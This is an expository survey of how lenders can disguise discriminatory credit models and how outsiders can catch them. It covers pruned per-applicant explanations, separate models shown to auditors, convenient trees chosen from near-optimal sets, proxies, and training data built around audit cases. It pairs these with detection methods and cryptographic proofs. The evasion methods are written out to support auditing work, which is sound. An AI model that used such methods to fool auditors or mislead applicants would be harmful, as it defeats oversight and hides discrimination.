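*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) describes a readable model whose bias is plain to see. The model adds up points for a credit-card customer, including 5 for each of two late payments and 2 for being a woman, then subtracts 10. If the result is above zero, it predicts that the customer will default. A man with only those two late payments scores 0, so the model predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record scores 2, so it predicts that she will default.

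Most lenders keep their models secret, though, so applicants have only the bank's word for what the tree contains.

### A separate tree for each applicant

In the bouncer problem, introduced earlier, a guest has to work out whether the bouncer's stated reason is the real one. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how a provider, in the bouncer's position, can prevent this. The provider divides the features into lawful ones and forbidden ones, which it doesn't want to admit using. It makes each decision with its real model, then builds a second model for that applicant only, which ignores the forbidden features but gives the same decision. It then explains the second model instead of the real one.

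If the real model is a decision tree, the provider can get the second one by pruning. It starts at the top and treats each test as follows:

- If the test uses a forbidden feature, it deletes the test and the branch that the applicant didn't take, and joins up the branch that they did take.
- If the test uses a lawful feature, it keeps the test but puts a dummy answer, the opposite of the applicant's decision, on the branch that they didn't take.

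Suppose the bank wants to hide its use of age. Two applicants each earn 8,000 and have saved 3,000, but one is 22 and the other is 40:

| Test in the real tree | Applicant aged 22 | Applicant aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Is income at least 5,000? | Yes. Keep the test. | Yes. Keep the test. |
| Aged 25 or over? | No. Delete the test and go straight to savings. | Yes. Delete the test and go straight to "approve". |
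| Are savings at least 5,000? | No. Keep the test. | Disappears with the deleted branch. |
| Explanation | Denied, because income is at least 5,000 but savings are below 5,000 | Approved, because income is at least 5,000 |

The dummy answers lead to some absurd decisions. For example, the 22-year-old's pruned tree approves everyone who earns less than 5,000. Nobody sees this because the explanation covers only the applicant's own path. A more careful bank could also avoid the problem by leaving the original refusal in place.

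Everything in the 22-year-old's letter is true, and the real tree did test their savings. The letter misleads by implying that the bank refuses everyone with that income and those savings. Zhong and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation would require the bank to add "aged under 25", but the applicant can't tell that anything is missing.

Pruning works less well on a tree that relies heavily on forbidden features. In the published version of their paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) consider a club that decides by gender alone. Once the club has pruned that test, it has to tell men that it admits everyone and women that it admits nobody.

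### What one explanation can prove, and what two can

A single explanation never exposes the lie. Take an applicant with lawful features *a* who received the decision *y*, and consider this model, which looks only at an applicant's lawful features *l*:

$$C'(l)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } l=a\\ \text{the opposite of } y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A model can be built that ignores the forbidden features and gives this applicant the right decision. A bank that honestly used this model could have sent the same letter, so the applicant can't rule out that the bank is honest. The same construction works for any applicant and any decision.

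This model amounts to the explanation "because you are you", which would satisfy nobody, but the bank can choose from many others. Every lawful model can be paired with the one that gives everybody the opposite answer. Exactly one model in each pair agrees with the applicant's decision, so half of all lawful models would serve as cover for it.

Comparing two decisions can expose the lie. Le Merrer and Trédan look for an "incoherent pair", two applicants with identical lawful features who get opposite decisions, such as the 22-year-old and the 40-year-old. A model that used only lawful features could not have produced both results, because it would have received the same input for both applicants.

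If the bank's decisions depend on forbidden features, a contradictory pair must exist, meaning two applicants with the same lawful features who get different decisions. Without such a pair, the decisions would depend on the lawful features alone, and the model would be lawful. But there may be only one such pair, and in the worst case an outsider would have to try every possible application to find it.

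### How many pairs an outsider has to try

Le Merrer and Trédan measured the difficulty on the German credit data. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status (a single feature), age, and whether the person was a foreign worker. They gave each of 50 borrowers the forbidden features of the other 49 and counted how often the prediction changed. The prediction changed 4.25% of the time when they swapped all four features.

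If each pair has a probability *p* of exposing the bank, and the pairs are independent, an outsider who wants to be 99% sure of catching it needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

pairs. The published counts are higher than this formula gives for the average rates. They fit a 99.9% standard instead, and the counts for employment and age appear to have changed places:

| Features swapped | Chance per pair | Published count for 99% | Formula at 99% | Formula at 99.9% |
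|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |

The correction doesn't help applicants much, since few could submit even 107 pairs of applications before the bank blocked them. Networks also differ widely from these averages. For a network one standard deviation below the average, the chance per pair is 1.12% when all four features change, so an outsider would need 409 pairs.

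Stronger discrimination is easier to catch. Suppose a bank approves a share *P* of a favoured group and only α times that share of another group, and that nobody would do worse by belonging to the favoured group. Comparing a pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's group then exposes the bank with probability *P*(1 − α). If *P* is 60% and α is 0.8, the cut-off in a common US test for discrimination, each pair has a 12% chance of exposing the bank, and 37 pairs have a 99% chance.

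Random swapping is also a poor way to search for contradictions. Two applications to the loan tree that differ only in their randomly chosen ages contradict each other only about 4% of the time. But the 22-year-old who suspects that age was the problem can change it to 40 and find a contradiction on the first attempt. Le Merrer and Trédan accept that more efficient searches may exist.

All of this testing looks for contradictory pairs of decisions, without using the explanations. A readable explanation gives applicants another way to catch the bank, because it also implies how the bank should decide other people's applications. If the bank tells the 22-year-old that it refused them for having an income of at least 5,000 and savings below 5,000, a loan to anyone else who fits that description contradicts the letter, even if their exact figures are different. When applications are spread evenly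 over the possible answers on the form, the tree approves 91% of the people who fit, so two customers who compared letters would have a good chance of exposing the bank. A list of LIME weights implies much less about other applicants.

The bank can make its reasons harder to check by writing vaguer letters, or by padding them with conditions that few other people meet. Faithful Defense also uses padding to hinder copiers, so a bank could defend the padding as a security measure while using it to stop customers from checking. Customers who compare letters also have to reveal their savings and employment to each other.

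### Publishing one tree and deciding with another

A bank that publishes its tree can still use a different model to make the decisions. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) formalizes this kind of model swapping, in which a platform has one model for its users and another for the auditor. The platform receives all the auditor's test cases at once, computes its real answers, and changes enough of them to look fair.

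It may not need to change many. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an auditor who compares approval rates between two groups. If the real gap is *d*, the permitted gap is ε and the smaller group has *n*<sub>min</sub> test cases, the provider has to change at least

$$\lceil(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}\rceil$$

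answers. With 200 test cases in each group, every changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. The provider can therefore hide one point of excess disparity by changing 2 of its 400 answers, and 15 points by changing 30.

Companies do tailor what inspectors see. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scam adverts in its Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam adverts, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying all its advertisers.

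An auditor can catch a provider by including cases whose real answers are already known, for instance from ordinary customers. With 20 such cases that the provider can't recognise, the auditor has a 79% chance of catching a provider that changed 30 of 400 answers, but only a 10% chance if it changed two.

A published readable model makes these checks much easier, because every applicant can compare the bank's decision with the tree's. If the bank secretly refuses people from one neighbourhood, a 40-year-old who lives there and has an income of 8,000 can see that the published tree would have approved them.

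This protection is incomplete, however, because the bank could publish a strict tree and quietly waive it for people it prefers. Suppose it approves young men who have too little in savings but refuses young women in the same position. Each woman who checks the published tree finds that it was applied correctly to her, and the men have no reason to complain. Someone has to compare the men's results with the women's to discover the lie, so the bouncer problem returns even though the tree is public.

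### Choosing a convenient tree

A bank can also describe its model truthfully but mislead people about why it chose that model. Many readable models may predict about equally well, so the bank can pick the one that suits it and then say that it simply followed the data.

Langlade and colleagues calculated how much choice this leaves. They used samples of 500 credit-card customers in Taiwan and looked for the models that were hardest on women and hardest on men, among those close to the best accuracy. "Close" here means that a model's error is no more than 5% of the way from the best model's error to the error of predicting the same outcome for everyone. They tried points scores and decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin:

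| Type of model | Hardest on women | Hardest on men |
|---|---|---|
| Points score, up to 15 weights | Predicts default 18.5 points more often for women | 7.7 points more often for men |
| Points score, up to 9 weights | 9.8 points more often for women | Still 1.7 points more often for women |
| Decision diagram, up to 7 tests | 28.0 points more often for women | 20.0 points more often for men |
| Decision diagram, up to 4 tests | 27.3 points more often for women | 19.7 points more often for men |

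These are averages over five samples, and the results varied a lot, with standard deviations of 6 to 14 points. Still, a lender that wanted a model biased in either direction could probably have found a readable one that predicted almost as well as the best.

Limiting the points score to nine weights cut the range from about 26 points to 8. Limiting the decision diagrams to four tests made hardly any difference, perhaps because each test can combine many features, so the model can still be complicated.

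A strict size limit can also give the owner an excuse for unequal outcomes. On average, every sufficiently accurate score with nine weights predicted default more often for women than for men. US companies can defend unequal outcomes as a "business necessity" if no less discriminatory alternative would meet the same objectives. Langlade and colleagues suggest that a legal requirement for very simple models could justify a disparity this way. An owner who chose the size limit itself would have a much weaker case, because a slightly longer score might have removed the disparity.

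Finding a convenient tree used to take a lot of computing, because there are about 8.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> trees with up to four levels of tests on 20 yes-or-no features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, PRAXIS, that lists almost all the near-optimal small trees in time proportional to the number it finds. The user can then search the list for the best tree for any other purpose.

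Heile and colleagues want people to use this freedom to choose fairer models or apply expert knowledge. A bank could just as easily use it to look for the tree that approves the fewest young people. But a regulator with the same data could run the same search and ask why the bank passed over a fairer tree of equal accuracy and size.

### Proxies and scores from elsewhere

A published tree can discriminate by age without mentioning age. Suppose nobody can open a bank account before the age of 18, and the bank replaces "aged 25 or over" with "first bank account at least seven years old". No applicant under 25 can pass the new test. The bank can now truthfully tell the 22-year-old that it refused them for a short credit history and low savings, and anyone can confirm this from the tree.

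The search for contradictory pairs would miss this. If the 22-year-old resubmits the application with only the age changed to 40, the bank refuses it again, because the tree doesn't use age. Le Merrer and Trédan exclude such substitutes from their analysis, noting that substitutes make the problem harder. An auditor would have to compare approval rates for younger and older applicants, or change the age together with everything that normally changes with it.

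A readable model lets people see which substitute to ask about, but not whether the bank had a good reason for using it. The age of someone's oldest account is an ordinary feature in credit data, and it may help predict repayment even among people of the same age. An auditor needs data on who repaid to check whether it does.

A readable tree can also hide the reasons for a decision in an input that someone else calculated. The FICO home-loan data, a standard test for readable credit models, include a risk score from an outside model. If a bank published the rule "deny if the outside score is below 65", an applicant who scored 60 could follow the rule but wouldn't know why they got that score, and couldn't check it for typing errors or the use of a forbidden feature.

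The refusal in the Austrian phone-contract case also rested on an outside assessment that the customer couldn't inspect. A model is only as readable as its least readable important input, so publishing the final rule isn't enough if the result depends mostly on a secret score.

### Changing the result for one person

Sometimes an owner wants a particular result in a single case, for example when an applicant is suing. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to get it. In soft manipulation, the owner trains many plausible models and keeps one that gives the desired result. In hard manipulation, the owner edits the numbers inside an already trained model.

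For soft manipulation, they trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models on each of four datasets. They counted the people whose decision at least one model reversed while predicting nearly as well as a reference model, which they had chosen without regard to any individual. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, and allowed it to be 1% worse. Requiring the models to do well on several other measures too, including a check for group disparities on three of the datasets, reduced the number of reversals but didn't prevent them:

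| Data | Decisions reversible, Brier score only | Decisions reversible, several measures |
|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| US census incomes | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Hard manipulation is more powerful, and Chou and colleagues prove when it works. They consider models of the form

$$f(x)=\psi\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(x)\big).$$

Here φ(*x*) is a list of numbers the model derives from a person's features, θ is a list of weights, and ψ is an increasing function that turns the weighted total into a prediction. For a collection of trees, φ(*x*) records which leaf the person reaches in each tree, and θ contains the values of the leaves. The owner can change any one person's prediction without affecting anyone with a different φ(*x*) if and only if the different lists φ(*x*) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted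 sum of the others.

The proof uses *w*, the part of the target's vector that is at right angles to everyone else's. Adding a multiple of *w* to the weights changes the target's total without changing anyone else's. If the vectors are not independent, *w* is zero for at least one person. That person's total is a combination of other people's totals, so it can't change while theirs stay fixed.

A score built from two tiny trees shows both cases. One tree assigns points by whether income is low or high, and the other by whether savings are low or high. Suppose the bank adds 1 to the value for low income and subtracts 1 from the value for high savings. An applicant with low income and low savings gains a point, while applicants with one low and one high value keep the same score. But an applicant with high income and high savings loses a point. If the bank also has to keep that person's score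 fixed, the edit is impossible. More trees would give the bank more values to adjust.

Large collections of trees easily meet the theorem's condition. Chou and colleagues could reverse the decision for every person in their validation data except one, within the same 1% limit. The models were very large. The one for COMPAS had 24,000 trees and 616,100 leaves, for data on 5,278 defendants. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that model files this large could look implausible to anyone who saw them.

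Whether an auditor catches the manipulation depends on what the owner has to disclose:

| What the auditor has | Model edited by hand | Model selected from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not caught | Not caught |
| Also the ability to test the model on chosen inputs | Not caught | Not caught |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Not caught |
| Also a plan that the owner registered before training | Caught | Caught |

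Chou and colleagues assume that owners will avoid outright lies in their documents, since those could bring severe penalties, but will describe an edit vaguely as "post-processing". An owner willing to hand over false code could do more. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found none that requires a registered plan. For credit scoring, the US rules they list guarantee access only to documentation, while the GDPR in some cases gives access to the model and its training data.

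A registered plan suits one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. For models in constant use, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that a dispute is about the model that made the decision and not a newer one.

### Why a small tree is harder to edit for one person

Chou and colleagues tested large collections of trees and neural networks, so applying their theorem to a short tree is an inference. In a single tree, φ(*x*) records only which leaf *x* falls in. The vectors for different leaves are always independent, so the owner can change the value of any leaf without affecting the others. But everyone in a leaf has the same φ, so their predictions all change together. The bank can't approve the 22-year-old by editing a leaf without also approving every other young applicant with enough income and too little in savings.

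That makes the edit more costly. Suppose a share *s* of applicants reaches a leaf, a share *r* of them repay, and the tree correctly predicts *r*. Changing the prediction to *v* raises the Brier score by

$$s\,(v-r)^2.$$

The bank has to move *v* to about 0.5 to reverse the decision. With the confidence scores used earlier and an invented mix of applicants, the loan tree has a Brier score of 0.131, and reversing each leaf has this effect:

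| Leaf | Share of applicants | Share who repay | Increase in the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 30% | 9% | 38% |
| Enough income, aged 25 or over | 55% | 84% | 49% |
| Enough income, under 25, enough savings | 5% | 72% | 1.8% |
| Enough income, under 25, too little savings | 10% | 34% | 2.0% |

None of these edits would stay within a 1% limit. If the bank had a flexible model and could change the prediction for only the 22-year-old out of 10,000 applicants, the score would rise by at most about 0.01%.

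To single out one person, the bank would have to add tests that apply to almost nobody else, like the earlier exception for the 43-year-old. Such a branch is easy to spot in a published tree. The bank could also look for another accurate tree with a lower age threshold, but a threshold of 22 would let in everyone aged 22 to 24.

This limit protects individuals much better than groups. A bank that wants to refuse young people in general doesn't mind that changing a leaf's decision changes it for everyone in the leaf, and the table shows that the bank could reverse the decision for young savers with a loss of less than 2%.

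### How much room readability leaves for deceit

Small models also give an owner less freedom to choose each answer independently of the others. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot (2024) proves that if a platform's models can fit any data, no way of choosing test cases beats random sampling for estimating properties such as the gap in approval rates. The paper's experiments confirmed that more flexible models are harder to audit reliably.

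An auditor who knows the general shape of the loan tree can work out all its thresholds from about 35 well-chosen answers. Once the bank has given those answers, if it has to stay consistent with some tree of that shape, all its other decisions are fixed. If it can use any model, it has settled only 35 applications out of 80 million and can decide the rest as it likes. The simplicity that makes a readable model easy to copy therefore also makes it harder to lie about.

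But the auditor can't tell from the tree, or from any number of correct answers, that the bank will use the same tree for the next applicant. The bank has to prove that separately, for example with a cryptographic commitment and a proof for each decision.

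## How can an outsider check the explanation of a hidden model?

Outsiders can test a hidden model's explanations by comparing those given to many people, but this only works if each explanation covers a large enough group. Otherwise they need the owner's cooperation. A bank can use cryptography to prove that a decision came from one fixed decision tree without revealing the tree. It can also prove that it computed a LIME explanation correctly, but not that the explanation describes the model well.

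### Comparing explanations across people

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two checks. Consistency means that people who receive the same explanation get the same decision. Sufficiency means that everyone the explanation fits gets that decision, whatever explanation they received themselves. For an applicant *x* with decision *f*(*x*), sufficiency is

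$$\Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\mid \text{the explanation given to } x \text{ also fits } x'\big).$$

The pruned letters from the bouncer problem pass the consistency check but fail the sufficiency check. The bank refuses every young applicant who gets the letter citing low savings, so consistency is 100%. But the stated reason also applies to older people with low savings, whom the bank approves, so sufficiency is only 9%, assuming evenly spread applications as before. A letter that honestly added "aged under 25" would score 100% on both checks.

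Sufficiency can be measured only if people can tell whom an explanation applies to. A rule makes this clear, but a list of LIME or SHAP values does not, so Dasgupta and colleagues test those methods only for consistency. SHAP always passes because identical SHAP values add up to the same prediction. The forged SHAP explanations described earlier would pass for the same reason.

Both checks need explanations that apply to more than one person. If a bank reports LIME weights to several decimal places, almost every customer gets a unique list and has nobody to compare it with. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible in such cases.

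### How many decisions an auditor needs

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much data an auditor needs to check explanations against a model's decisions. They treat an explanation as a region around the case being explained, plus a simple rule that should predict the model's decisions in that region. The auditor receives randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, and estimates how many of the explanations are badly wrong within their regions.

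The number of cases an outsider needs depends mainly on λ, the share of the population that the narrowest explanation covers, and grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a method that succeeds with about that many cases. With far fewer, any auditing method will fail at least a third of the time on some models.

An auditor can test an explanation only on other people it covers. The smallest leaf of the loan tree contains 5% of the applicants in the mix used earlier, so an auditor who wants about 30 people from that leaf needs around 600 decisions. If an explanation covered one person in a million, the auditor would need 30 million. Padding the letter to the 40-year-old reduced the number of people it covered in the bank's records from 100 to 10, so testing it would take about ten times as many decisions.

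An explanation of a complicated model with many features may cover very few cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model's decision alternates from one sphere to the next. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong about at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3<sup>1−*d*</sup> of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion.

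They conclude that customers who pool their decisions can never guarantee that such explanations are true. They accept that rule-like explanations remain checkable on tables with few features, which favors short trees. Their results don't cover SHAP, and an auditor who can choose the cases might need fewer to test any one explanation.

This check requires someone to collect the 600 decisions. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) object in *ExpProof* that such checks put the whole burden on customers, who rarely see any decision but their own. A cryptographic proof shifts that burden to the bank.

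### Committing to the loan tree

*Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to prove that a decision tree made a given decision without revealing the tree. The method relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string.

*Paper Review* (2023), a summary of their work, describes how an owner commits to a tree from the bottom up. For the loan tree, the bank would do the following:

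1. Hash each final decision.
2. Hash the savings test, including its threshold, together with the hashes of the two decisions below it.
3. Do the same for the age test and then for the income test, each time including the hashes of both branches.
4. Combine the result with a secret random number, hash it once more and publish the string.

If the bank later changes the age threshold from 25 to 24, the tree no longer matches the string. Without the random number, a copier who knew the tree's shape could hash it with every possible set of thresholds, roughly 80 million in all, and look for a match.

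When the 22-year-old applies, the bank sends the decision with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank knows a path through a tree, and a random number, that meet these conditions:

- At every test, the applicant's own figures lead to the next step on the path.
- The path ends in the decision that the bank announced.
- The path, combined with the hashes of the branches beside it, reproduces the published string.

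The bank's software turns these conditions into arithmetic equations and proves that it has secret values satisfying all of them. Without such values, it has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. The applicant's software checks the proof using the application, the decision and the published string, and the check doesn't reveal the thresholds or the path.

So far, the 22-year-old has proof of the refusal but no reason for it. The bank could give a reason by listing the tests on the path and proving that they are exactly the tests on that path in the committed tree. This would rule out the pruned letter, because the hashes wouldn't match if the bank left out the age test. Alternatively, the bank could keep the thresholds secret and prove only that the path tests income, age and savings and nothing else. A copier would then learn much less than from an exact rule, and the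 applicant would still know that age was involved.

According to *Paper Review*, the bank can save work by fitting each proof to the length of the applicant's path through the tree, but the proof then reveals that length. In the loan tree, low earners face one test, other applicants aged 25 or over face two, and the rest face three. A copier could use these lengths to tell some leaves apart, much as Tramèr and colleagues used confidence scores. The bank can prevent this by fitting every proof to the longest path.

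### What tree proofs cost

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a tree with 1,029 nodes and 23 levels, whereas the loan tree has only seven nodes. Proving the tree's accuracy on 5,000 cases with 54 features took 250 seconds, or a twentieth of a second per case. A proof for one applicant would probably take longer than a twentieth of a second, because the 5,000 cases share the work of hashing the tree. The proof for all 5,000 cases took up 287 kilobytes, and checking it took 15.6 seconds.

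Campanelli, Faonio and colleagues, in *Lookup Arguments*, reduce the cost by storing the tree as a table, with a row for each leaf:

| Income | Age | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 | Any | Any | Deny |
| 5,000 or more | 25 or over | Any | Approve |
| 5,000 or more | Under 25 | 5,000 or more | Approve |
| 5,000 or more | Under 25 | Below 5,000 | Deny |

The bank commits to the table, then proves that the applicant's figures fit one of its rows and that this row contains the announced decision, without revealing which row it is. The proofs are a few kilobytes instead of hundreds. In their detailed comparison with Zhang and colleagues' method, Campanelli and colleagues estimate that proving is almost ten times faster and checking about a hundred times faster.

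A dishonest bank could commit to a table that doesn't represent a tree. It could copy the last row and change the decision in the copy to "approve". Both rows would fit the 22-year-old, so the bank could prove either a refusal or an approval from the same commitment. Zhang and colleagues assume that the owner generates the commitment honestly. Campanelli and colleagues drop this assumption by having the owner prove once, at the start, that the table represents a tree.

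### Proving a LIME explanation

Yadav and colleagues' system, ExpProof, does for LIME what these methods do for trees. The bank commits to its model's weights and to LIME's settings. For each applicant, it then proves the decision and every step of the explanation:

1. The bank has already committed to a random number, and the applicant now supplies another. Their sum determines the variations that LIME tries, so neither side can choose them.
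2. The bank proves what the committed model predicts for each variation.
3. It proves that the linear model fits those predictions about as well as possible, and that it has reported the features with the largest weights.

The shared random number keeps a provider from running the software a thousand times and disclosing only the most convenient explanation, because in ExpProof the bank gets only one set of variations per request.

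Fitting the linear model inside a proof would be slow, so the bank does it beforehand and proves only that the result is good enough. It uses a companion problem whose solutions give lower limits on the best achievable error. If *l*(*w*) is the error of the bank's solution, *l*(*w*\*) the best possible error and *g*(*v*) one of these limits, then

$$l(w)-l(w^*)\le l(w)-g(v).$$

The bank proves that the right-hand side is tiny, so its solution must be close to the best one.

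Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets: census incomes, credit-card defaults and German credit. They used neural networks with 32 hidden neurons and random forests with five or six trees. With 300 variations per explanation, the slowest version of standard LIME took about 1.5 minutes to prove for the networks, and each proof took 0.12 seconds to check. The largest proof was 13 kilobytes. They recommend a slightly faster version. They also tried BorderLIME, which first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps when an applicant is so far from any threshold that all the variations get the same decision.

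| What the owner proves | Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 5,000 cases | Tree with 1,029 nodes | 250 seconds | 15.6 seconds | 287 KB |
| One LIME explanation | Small network | 70 seconds | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| One LIME explanation | Small forest | 121 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| One BorderLIME explanation | Small network | 291 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
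| One BorderLIME explanation | Small forest | 508 seconds | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

Zhang and colleagues proved 5,000 tree decisions in about the time ExpProof takes to prove three or four LIME explanations of a tiny network, though the comparison is rough because the proof systems and machines were different. The difference is mainly because a tree decision involves one path, whereas a LIME explanation involves 300 predictions and a fitted model. A lender that decides within days could spend a minute or two on each applicant's proof, but a much larger network would take longer.

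### Correctly computed is not the same as true

A LIME explanation is an approximation even when it is proved. The proof guarantees that the bank ran LIME properly on the committed model, but the linear model may fit badly near the applicant. A proved path through a decision tree is the actual reason for the decision, because it contains exactly the tests that led to the 22-year-old's refusal.

Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop an owner from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. A bank that did this would commit to the rigged model and run LIME on it honestly, and every proof would pass. A path proof prevents this because the explanation consists of the same tests that produce the decision.

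Some researchers suggest that owners should also prove how they trained the model. Such proofs exist for several kinds of model, and *ZKBoost* (2026) provides them for XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the results of many decision trees. But an owner who trains a model correctly can still cheat by choosing the training data.

### Passing an audit with a bad model

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) attacks schemes in which an owner proves to an auditor that a hidden model is accurate or fair. These schemes check the model on a particular set of test cases. An owner who sees those cases before committing to a model can build training data around them.

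Suppose the audit set includes a 40-year-old who earns 8,000, has saved 6,000 and repaid a loan. The bank puts this person in its training data with the correct answer, "approve". It then adds six near-copies, each with one figure moved slightly up or down, and labels them all "deny". After doing the same for every other audit case, it trains a tree until each leaf contains only one answer. The tree gets every audit case right and denies almost everybody else. The bank did train the tree on this data, so a proof of training would pass too.

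Luck and colleagues tried a version of this attack on decision trees for six datasets, usually with 1,000 audit cases. To make the trees as inaccurate as possible, they also reversed the labels on the rest of the training data. The trees could be over 99% accurate in the audit and under 30% accurate on new data from the same source. In a similar attack on fairness audits, the gap between men and women was close to zero for the audit cases and close to 100 percentage points for everyone else. Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reliably expose the attack, because the owner could add extra copies of the audit cases until the two sets looked alike. Preliminary experiments suggest that variations also work on XGBoost and neural networks.

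They then reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of these, including Zhang and colleagues' accuracy proofs, are vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, which the schemes' descriptions allow. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but a proof about 1,000 known people doesn't guarantee anything about the next applicant.

A short tree has little room for this attack, because singling out each audit case takes several tests. A standard argument from learning theory puts a number on the limit. If an owner can choose among *M* possible models after seeing *n* randomly drawn audit cases, the chance that any of those models is more than δ less accurate on the whole population than in the audit is at most

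$$M e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

There are about 5.12 million trees with four leaves and 20 yes-or-no features, as calculated earlier. With 1,000 audit cases, it is 99% certain that none of these trees loses more than 10 percentage points outside the audit, even if the bank knows every case in advance. With 10,000 cases, the figure is about 3 points. The bank would have to prove that its tree is that small, but wouldn't have to show the tree.

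### Committing first and testing afterwards

Luck and colleagues propose a fix that works for models of any size. The owner commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the owner proves the result on those cases. The owner can't tailor the model to the test cases because they are drawn after the commitment.

The auditor still has to allow for chance. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 28%, and the auditor passes any model that errs on at most 30% of 10,000 fresh cases. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is 28% or less is then below 0.1%, as is the chance of passing one whose true rate is above 32%. Halving these two-point margins at the same confidence takes four times as many cases.

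The auditor can't reuse the cases once the owner has seen them, and a bank that updates its tree needs a new audit. The repair also doesn't extend easily to proofs that a model protects its training data. An owner can weaken that protection by including the same person's record several times, and the auditor can't draw a new set of training data.

### Questions the provider can't recognise

Many companies will not agree to run their models inside a cryptographic proof, so researchers have looked for audits that limit cheating when the auditor sees only the model's answers. Godinot and colleagues cite 2022 work by Yan and Zhang in which the auditor chooses each question based on earlier answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* instead uses what the auditor already knows about the correct answers, which works only if the provider doesn't know exactly what the auditor knows.

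Godinot and colleagues' own method, published in August 2026, hides from the provider which answers the auditor collects. The provider answers a large set of cases, say 2,000, and fixes its answers with a cryptographic commitment. The auditor then collects 400 of them by private information retrieval, a technique for fetching an item from a database without revealing which one. For each answer, the auditor encrypts a list that has a 1 at the position it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider, which cannot decrypt the list, multiplies it by its answers and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. For a small database, fetching an answer takes about a millisecond.

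A provider that wants to hide unfairness can no longer alter just the 400 answers that matter. Let *d* be the real gap in approval rates, ε the permitted gap, *n*<sub>min</sub> the size of the smaller group among the collected cases and *N*<sub>min</sub> its size in the large set. Godinot and colleagues show that the provider can pass with probability 1 − δ by changing

$$\left(|d|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

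answers. The square root is a safety margin, which the provider needs because the 400 cases might happen to show a larger gap than the full 2,000.

The advantage over an ordinary audit comes entirely from this margin. Suppose the real gap is 20 points, the permitted gap is 5 and the two groups are equal in size. In an ordinary audit, as in the earlier example, the provider changes 30 of 400 answers, or 7.5%. Without a margin, it would change 150 of 2,000, also 7.5%, so an auditor who slips in cases with known answers would be no more likely to catch the provider. But the provider would then fail the audit about half the time. Its safest choice is to remove the gap completely by changing 200 answers, or 10%. With 20 known cases that the provider can't recognise, the chance of catching it rises from 79% to 88%.

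In Godinot and colleagues' tests, the chance of detection often roughly doubled. For racial disparities in the COMPAS data, it rose from 37% to 60% with 20 known cases. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. But in all seven tests the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap, so in the hidden audit they had the provider remove the whole gap. The doubling is largely a result of assuming the provider would do this, and a provider willing to take more risk would change fewer answers. Detection stayed below 3% on a set of online posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases.

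The method tests fairness, not explanations, although an auditor could in principle collect explanations the same way. It also can't stop a provider that answers the 2,000 cases fairly from treating real customers differently.

An inspector with access to the model's internal workings has a better chance of noticing false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated developers who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Access to the hidden layers helped most in detecting these false reports, and the early layers were the most useful. For measuring fairness gaps, more test cases and computing power mattered more than access. The models were small and the tasks artificial, and a developer who falsifies answers might also falsify the internal signals.

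### What no proof covers

A proof doesn't check whether the figures in the application are correct. If a clerk types savings of 300 instead of 6,000, the bank can still prove that its tree correctly refused someone with 300. The applicant can catch this mistake because their software needs the figures to check the proof. But they can't catch an error in a credit score that another company calculated unless that company also provides a proof.

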